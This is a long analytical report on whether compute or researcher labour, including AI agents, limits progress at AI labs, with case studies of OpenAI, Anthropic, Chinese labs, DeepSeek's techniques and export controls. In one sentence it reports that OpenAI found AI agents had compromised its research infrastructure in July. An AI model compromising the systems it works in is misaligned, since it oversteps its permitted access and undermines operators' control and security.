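Counting experiments can't separate the effect of agents from that of compute, because both increased over the same period. Suppose a researcher used to run 10 experiments a month and now runs 20. The researcher may have had spare GPUs but no time to write the code until agents could write it, or may have had the code ready but too few GPUs to run it until new hardware arrived. The researcher could also have run twice as many experiments of half the size on the same compute.

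To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to publish the average GPU-hours per experiment and how long finished code waits in the queue. Longer waits after agents came into wide use would suggest that compute had become the main limit. In a stronger test, OpenAI would give new GPUs to a random half of its teams a few months before the rest, while all teams used the same agents.

More experiments do not necessarily mean more progress, because when agents make experiments easy to start, researchers may run some that they would once have rejected as unpromising. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

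### The same dispute at Anthropic

In a 2026 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

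Training compute is only part of the compute that research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by AI. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and 36 percent to extra R&D compute.

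That result assumes Anthropic could expand its R&D compute at a constant cost. If chips were hard to get, or the company had to take them from paying customers, it would probably have added less compute, and more of the credit should go to AI assistance. METR's 80 percent figure may also depend on how credit is divided, since the extra GPUs might have been of little use until AI produced more experiments to run on them.

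One Anthropic researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the view that compute becomes scarcer when agents take over the coding. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

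The researcher and METR could both be right, because a company can buy more of something its staff find scarce. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this pays for serving customers, so the increase is only partly a response to researchers' needs.

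### GPUs that lost their first use

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give more direct evidence that its researchers had other uses for their GPUs. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers could then run Astra only in more secure environments.

Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85 percent of the decline. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these GPUs and that total use fell by about 2 percent.

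The restriction resembles a quasi-experiment because it came from a security concern, not a judgement that Astra research had become less useful. Researchers found other work for most of the freed GPUs within a week. If compute had been abundant, many of those GPUs would probably have stayed idle.

This still doesn't measure the value of that work. Researchers had given the GPUs to Astra first, presumably because they expected more from it. OpenAI also had to pay for the hardware whether or not anyone used it, so running even a mediocre experiment was better than leaving a GPU idle.

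An earlier shutdown, by contrast, left teams temporarily without a safe system on which to use their GPUs, so more hardware would not have helped them much. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily closed a software service that it used for training. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

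### Better algorithms and the compute used to find them

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

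According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this limit includes reinforcement learning after pre-training. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" allows for the company's largest models to have used more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use little of Anthropic's compute. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40 percent utilization the run would take about 70 million H100-hours. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could finish the run in about two and a half days if all of them could work on one model. At $1.50 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $105 million, or roughly 1 percent of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

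With final runs of this size, compute would therefore be scarce at Anthropic only if the company needed most of its chips for other purposes, such as experiments, unreleased models and customers. The compute used for experiments helps explain how compute can be so important to research when better algorithms have contributed most of the progress. Researchers usually find a better algorithm by testing many candidates, most of which fail, and then retesting the best ones on larger models. In a comparison of final training runs, the improvement counts as algorithmic progress, and the compute used to find it is left out.

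Kaplan's statement implies that the size of a lab's final training runs is a poor guide to how much compute its research needs. It does not show how much less Anthropic would have discovered with half as many GPUs.

### Statements by executives and spending by companies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June 2026 that there "just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand. He also suggested that the lab with the most compute would win if the leading labs' models kept improving at a similar pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier that year and planned to spend much of it on infrastructure, so Brockman had a strong reason to describe compute as scarce and decisive. His remark about demand is also weak evidence that researchers lack GPUs, because it was mainly about customers' use of AI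 agents.

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the company looks better if algorithms matter more than large training runs. Researchers who leave a lab are not neutral either, since it is more comfortable to blame a stalled project on a shortage of compute than on a poor idea. The accounts from OpenAI's former staff are still useful because they describe specific refusals, and because sources in 2024 and 2026 described similar problems on different teams.

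Evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. Google reportedly responds to serious underperformance partly by reallocating compute, which suggests that its teams compete for a limited supply. Mark Zuckerberg claimed, as part of a recruiting campaign, that Meta offered the most compute per researcher. Epoch AI can only roughly estimate each lab's share of its parent company's chips, so outsiders can't check these claims against actual allocations.

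Companies' spending is better evidence of scarcity than their statements, because a company loses money if it buys chips it doesn't need. At $1.50 an hour, one H100 costs about $13,000 a year. Doubling the 436 H100-equivalents behind an average OpenAI researcher would cost about $5.7 million a year, almost three times the $1.94 million that put an industry AI researcher in the top 1 percent of earners in 2021. A company that pays this much for research compute must expect it to add millions of dollars' worth of output per researcher.

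That output could still be a small improvement. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year running models for customers, and its researchers find a way to cut that cost by 1 percent. This saves $200 million a year, enough to rent about 15,000 more H100s. The company could sensibly keep adding research compute even if doubling it led to only a few more such discoveries. A university that made the same discovery would have no such bill to reduce, so the prices companies will pay for compute are a poor guide to how much a university's research would gain from more compute.

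## Whether companies with less compute can keep up

Since 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Several of these companies have skilled researchers but much less compute than the leading US labs, and most estimates put their best models only four to eight months behind. They have copied the US labs' methods and, according to the US government, trained on the outputs of US models, so the small gap in capability doesn't show that they are as productive at research as the US labs.

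### The gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

Estimates for China as a whole are less certain, partly because many of its chips were smuggled in. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, was roughly a third of China's total compute. China would therefore have had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI used. Feith was arguing for stricter controls before a US Senate committee, but the figures come from outside analysts.

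Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap soon. Feith cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States.

Chinese companies have also rented US chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The controls made compute scarcer for Chinese developers but did not cut off their access to it.

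### The gap in capability

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used its own set of benchmarks and found a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, many of the strongest of which are Chinese. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the most recent figure, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

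| Period | Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 – December 2025 | Best Chinese and best US | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best US | CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| From January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an earlier US model | Progress Index | 93 days |

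The last figure understates the gap, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an earlier US model, not the current best. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. That is almost as much as the 13 points Moonshot gained between Kimi K2.6 and K3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Converting scores into months also requires choosing a method, since developers release models at irregular intervals. Suppose the best US model scores 140 in January, a new one scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and three months if measured from the July model, which it doesn't match. A straight line between the two US models reaches 145 in April, which gives a gap of six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,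 scaling01 prefers fitted lines because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the gap.

The choice of task matters even more. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the US lead, and analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Kimi K3 ranked first in a test where people compare websites and other interfaces built by models. But The Decoder reported that it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some US models solved close to 90 percent. British and American government testers also found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

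### DeepSeek's compressed attention memory

The best-known evidence that Chinese labs use compute efficiently comes from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes its methods in detail. One of its main innovations reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

A language model writes one token at a time and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key that helps determine how relevant the token is and a value that holds the information it contributes. Each layer has many attention heads, which make separate comparisons and normally need separate keys and values. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

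DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short summary for all the heads. If h is the layer's internal description of a token, the model calculates:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The summary c has only 512 numbers, and the model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ during training. Comparing a query q from the new token with an old key means calculating qᵀ(W₂c), which equals (W₂ᵀq)ᵀc. The GPU can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored summaries, without rebuilding the keys for each new token.

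This shortcut doesn't work with the usual way of recording word order, which rotates each key by an amount that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek put the position in a separate key of 64 numbers that all heads share. That brings the total to 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than with standard attention. At two bytes per number, the 60 layers of DeepSeek-V2 need about 7 gigabytes instead of 393 for a text of 100,000 tokens.

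DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V2 needs 93.3 percent less of this memory than its previous 67-billion-parameter model and generates up to 5.76 times as much text per second on the same hardware. The memory saving is smaller than 57-fold, even though DeepSeek also cut each stored number to about six bits, because the previous model's heads already shared some keys and values. Compressed attention mainly saves compute when a model is running. DeepSeek-V2 also cost 42.5 percent less to train, but mostly because it uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token.

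### DeepSeek's cheaper reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also requires a model to write a lot of text, because it has to attempt each problem before a program can score the answer. In the standard method, proximal policy optimization, developers train a second model alongside the first to predict the score. If an answer scores higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the first model more likely to produce it. The second model is often as large as the first.

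In early 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each with the group:

advantage = (answer's score − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

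At the 12 bytes per parameter needed for ordinary fine-tuning, a second model with 7 billion parameters would take up 84 gigabytes of memory, more than one H100 holds. Leaving it out saves that memory and roughly halves the operations spent on adjusting parameters, but not those spent on writing answers, which can be the larger part. Two drawbacks of GRPO are that the model learns nothing from a question if all four answers are right or all are wrong, and that every step in a correct answer gets the same credit, even a bad step.

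DeepSeek first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, whose score on a test of competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. It then used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The company later reported that turning its base model into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train the base model. GRPO alone doesn't explain how little compute this took, which also depended on a strong base model and on how long DeepSeek chose to train.

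### The argument that efficiency makes up for chips

*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) presents the case that scarcity pushed Chinese labs towards better methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that the labs had found ways to cut the cost of attention by a factor of ten, while US labs initially "just" used more compute. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, said Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of US models. But low prices for customers are weak evidence about research, because they can also come from smaller models or thinner profits.

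Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give the argument better support.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
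| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size, which makes GPT-5 a fairer comparison. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, came out three months earlier and scored five points higher. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and all the compute figures leave out experiments and any other models whose outputs the developer used.

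These companies were also short of compute only in comparison with the largest labs. Training DeepSeek's base model would have occupied all 248 GPUs in Stanford's Marlowe cluster for more than 15 months.

### Epoch AI's reply

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that a method narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones. If both groups adopt a method that doubles efficiency, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. DeepSeek published compressed attention and GRPO, so US labs can adopt them too.

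Compute-poor labs may have one advantage in finding new methods. Their training runs are many times smaller than those of compute-rich labs, so a failed run costs less and they can try riskier designs. Epoch AI thinks compute-rich labs have greater advantages. They can test more ideas, check whether a promising one still works in a large model, and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs.

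Some methods also save a larger share of compute as models grow, as Epoch AI believes the transformer did. Suppose a method makes training twice as efficient for a lab with 1 unit of compute and four times as efficient for a lab with 10. If both labs use it, the smaller one has the equivalent of 2 units and the larger one 40, so the gap grows from tenfold to twentyfold, even if the smaller lab invented the method.

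As evidence, Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed the transformer and reasoning models and did much of the work on how performance grows with compute. These companies had also hired many of the best researchers, which makes this record less decisive. Epoch AI accepts that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that compute-rich labs had them first. It concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but describes its evidence as limited.

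### The follower's advantage

A lab that follows others can skip much of the search for a method. Suppose a leading lab uses 1 unit of compute to test each of 20 ideas, finds one that works and uses 5 units for the final training run, for a total of 25. A follower that knows which idea worked might use 2 units to reproduce it and 5 for its own final run, for a total of 7. If the models are equally good, the follower seems 3.6 times as productive per unit of compute, but without the leader's result it would have had to search for the idea too.

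Even knowing that something is possible helps other groups build it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. An academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of AlphaFold 2, before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but it was less accurate, scoring about 80 percent on one measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

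Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. US labs can learn from Chinese papers and open-weight models too. But distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps compute-poor labs benefit from the work of compute-rich ones.

Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. According to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected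 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

In September 2026, three US agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models can do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning across many tasks.

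Recent delays suggest that distillation mattered. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.ai's own research could not fully replace the outputs of US models.

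### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling training costs also help followers reach old levels of capability without closing the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the leading groups can move further ahead. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student could afford that by 2021, but a company that still spent $1,000 could train a much better model.

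Their example has three groups: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with little compute. Budgets stay constant, and all three groups benefit equally from improvements in efficiency. The large investors reach a new capability first, and by the time the other two groups reach it, the large investors have reached more advanced ones.

A simple extension shows how a large compute gap can produce a short delay. If performance depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and this product grows at the same rate for leader and follower, then:

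delay in months = 12 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Assuming compute grows tenfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is 12 months behind. If distillation reduces the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, the delay falls to 5.7 months. That is within the range of the measured gaps, although the follower still has only a tenth of the compute and depends on the leader's models. Faster growth shortens the delay even if the follower's own research doesn't improve.

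Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which the two effects don't balance. On a task with a performance ceiling, the leaders have little left to gain and others catch up. When a new ability requires a minimum amount of compute, only the leaders have it for a while. Kimi K3 led in building interfaces and was far behind in the hardest mathematics, which is consistent with both patterns but could also reflect what Moonshot chose to train it for. Pilz and colleagues' model doesn't account for leading companies increasing their spending faster than others and keeping some improvements secret, both of which would widen the gap.

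### What Chinese developers say limits them

According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that access to advanced chips is their main constraint. Epoch AI reported that Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. These executives have some reason to stress the shortage, because it can excuse delays and support requests for government help. But they also have to attract customers and investors, which gives them a reason to play it down.

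Their plans are consistent with a real shortage. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips at foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

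If Moonshot's forecast is right, compute limits how fast the company can produce models, even with efficient methods such as the Muon optimizer. But a longer interval between models doesn't measure how many new ideas the company would lose. Z.ai responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three to four times as large. A shortage of compute may therefore slow new models but also encourage efficiency.

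### Export controls as a test of compute

The US controls on chip exports to China look like a quasi-experiment because the government imposed them for national security reasons, not because Chinese researchers had become less capable. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference study, compared benchmark results before and after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips and found that performance rose. This alone is weak evidence that the controls failed or that scarcity helped, because models were improving everywhere.

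Suppose the best Chinese model's score rises from 60 to 80 after a restriction, while the best US model's rises from 70 to 95. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 20 points for China, but China has fallen 5 points further behind the United States. Attributing that wider gap to the restriction assumes that both countries would otherwise have improved equally. US companies were greatly increasing their spending in the same years, so China might have fallen further behind even without the restriction.

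No other country makes a good substitute for the United States in this comparison. Ahmed and Wahed could build a synthetic control for AI conferences from 47 other conferences, but only the United States and China have several companies near the front of the field. France has Mistral, but a combination of countries with one or two such companies would not resemble China before 2022. Comparing Chinese companies with one another avoids this problem, but the export controls applied to all of them.

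The timing and strength of the controls are also unclear. Companies could buy chips before each restriction, and smuggling and overseas rental weakened the restrictions afterwards. The US government blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. Distillation makes the test even harder to interpret because it lets Chinese companies benefit from compute in the United States, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out.

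The November 2026 rule could allow a better comparison. Researchers could record how much each Chinese company relied on overseas chips before the rule, then check whether the most dependent ones slowed down more than the others. US labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so researchers would still have to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing training data in companies that had relied heavily on both.

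## What the comparisons imply about bottlenecks in AI research

Export controls lowered compute per researcher in China by making chips harder to get. Compute per researcher could also fall at the leading US labs if AI agents add research labour faster than the labs can add chips. Groups that already have little compute per researcher might then show how research at those labs would go.

### Compute per researcher when AI does the research

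Suppose a lab has 1 million H100s for research and 2,000 researchers, or 500 H100s per researcher. Over a few years, it triples its number of H100s, and its AI agents begin doing the work of another 298,000 researchers. Counting the agents' work, the lab then has 10 H100s per researcher, about as many GPUs as the better-equipped academics in the 2024 hardware survey could use for a few days.

The leading labs' compute is still growing fast. Anthropic's spending on it is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow once these labs use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, because their compute could then grow little faster than chip production. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time an expansion takes.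 Labour is already growing quickly. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday in August 2026. If the two kinds of workday were equally valuable, the agents alone would have cut compute per worker by about three-quarters.

The record of compute-poor groups gives some reason to think that a lab with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers might find many methods that save compute in large models, even if each researcher had few chips. Muon, for example, came from a contest run on eight GPUs and later saved compute in models with a trillion parameters.

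However, university groups often avoid the problems that need the most compute, so their success with benchmarks and theory is weak evidence about what limits a lab that has to keep improving its largest models. They also build on richer groups' work, as BERT's users did, and Chinese companies save compute by following ideas that US labs have already tested, which a lab at the front can't do. A method that works on a small model can be enough for a university team to publish, but it helps a leading lab only if it also improves the lab's best model.

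These differences make the future lab's position look easier than it would be, but another makes it look harder. The lab could put 100,000 of its 3 million H100s into one experiment, which thousands of separate university groups with ten GPUs each cannot do. A low average therefore limits a large lab less than a small one.

### The slow corporations thought experiment

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but whose researchers differ in number, speed and ability. The last row of the table shows the number of chips per employee at each company.

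| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

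NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. Relative to their thinking speed, the chips are 50 times slower, so the table lists AutomatedCorp with 200,000 H100s instead of 10 million.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, better and more plentiful labour would speed up progress at least tenfold with no extra compute. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp in speed and larger in numbers, so Greenblatt expects another speedup of at least tenfold, and most likely about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly but AutomatedCorp would gain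 little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about today's level.

The comparison already allows for some diminishing returns to adding researchers. The number of researchers rises fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second, but Greenblatt and Lifland treat each increase as worth a factor of roughly three.

One explanation for an asymmetry is that companies already balance labour against compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farm with 100 times less water loses most of its crop but one with 100 times more water gains little. A simple formula has the same property:

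progress = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ compute + 1 ÷ labour)

With both inputs at 1, progress is 1. Cutting labour to a hundredth makes progress about 50 times slower, while raising it to 100 only about doubles the rate of progress. If AI research works like this, SlowCorp would progress very slowly, and AutomatedCorp would speed up much less than its extra labour might suggest.

Greenblatt doubts that today's balance is so special, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and researchers have kept finding uses for it. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could also make the wheat argument about their own companies. They would conclude that researchers working at human speed would hardly help them, which seems wrong.

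A commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that research may be limited mainly by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. That number did not rise ten-million-fold, because the largest models grew as well. If so, we can learn little from the growth since AlexNet about what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments does not. A lab could build smaller models and run more experiments on them, but it would lose the benefits of size.

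SlowCorp might also fail for reasons that have little to do with the value of labour. Training a leading model usually takes longer than a week, and no company has tools that let one researcher use 625,000 GPUs. If companies had always worked under such conditions, they would have developed faster training runs and more automated experiments. Part of the tenfold gap therefore probably comes from imagining a sudden change. This makes the gap a poor guide to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers would have decades of working time to adapt.

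The thought experiment is a good challenge to anyone who is sure that limited compute would stop an acceleration. But it gives little support for any particular speedup, because the tenfold and twentyfold figures are both guesses.

### What research budgets imply

A lab's split of spending between compute and labour can be used to estimate the value of each to its research. If another dollar of compute would add more to research than another dollar of pay, a well-run lab should move money into compute until the gains are equal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that under these conditions the elasticity of research output with respect to an input equals that input's share of the budget.

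Suppose, for example, that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research pay in 2024, alongside its estimated $5 billion on R&D compute. One percent more compute would cost $50 million, and one percent more labour would cost $10 million. If the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, the extra compute adds five times as much to research effort, the combined contribution of both inputs, as the extra labour. If doubling both inputs would also double research effort, their elasticities add up to 1, so they are 5/6 (about 0.83) for compute and 1/6 (about 0.17) for labour. Doubling compute alone would then raise research effort by about 78 percent, and doubling labour alone would raise it by about 12 percent.

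The $1 billion for pay is an assumption. If pay were $2.5 billion, compute's share would fall from 83 to 67 percent. Actual budgets are closer to the lower figure. According to Epoch AI, compute made up about 75 percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute and staff in the first nine months of 2025, and 72 percent at Z.ai in the first half of the year. Anthropic's share for 2025 was about 59 percent, but its staff figure includes other costs. All three staff figures cover all employees, so compute's share of research spending alone was probably higher.

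The method also assumes that managers know what each input adds, can buy more of it at the same price, and care only about research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company does not spend optimally, its budget reflects what its managers believe about each input.

A fixed supply of chips would make compute look less important than it is. If OpenAI wanted more chips at the current price but could not get them, its last dollar of compute might add twice as much as its last dollar of pay. The ratio of compute's elasticity to labour's would then be 10 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and compute's elasticity would be 0.91. Labour can be scarce in the same way. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better researchers.

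Fundraising could have the opposite effect. A company might buy a huge cluster partly to convince investors that it can compete. If the last dollar spent on compute added only half as much to research as the last dollar spent on pay, compute's elasticity would be 0.71, below its 83 percent share of the budget.

### From small changes to large ones

Even a perfect budget shows only the effect of small changes in inputs. The effect of a hundredfold increase in labour depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, while if it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

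The table applies three values to the $5 billion and $1 billion budget, with compute fixed. The lowest is an estimate for US manufacturing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.0 times | 8.2 times | No limit |

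The highest estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, 2.58, comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs increased compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. At this elasticity, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to labour halves.

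Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. As those models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace these experiments at all.

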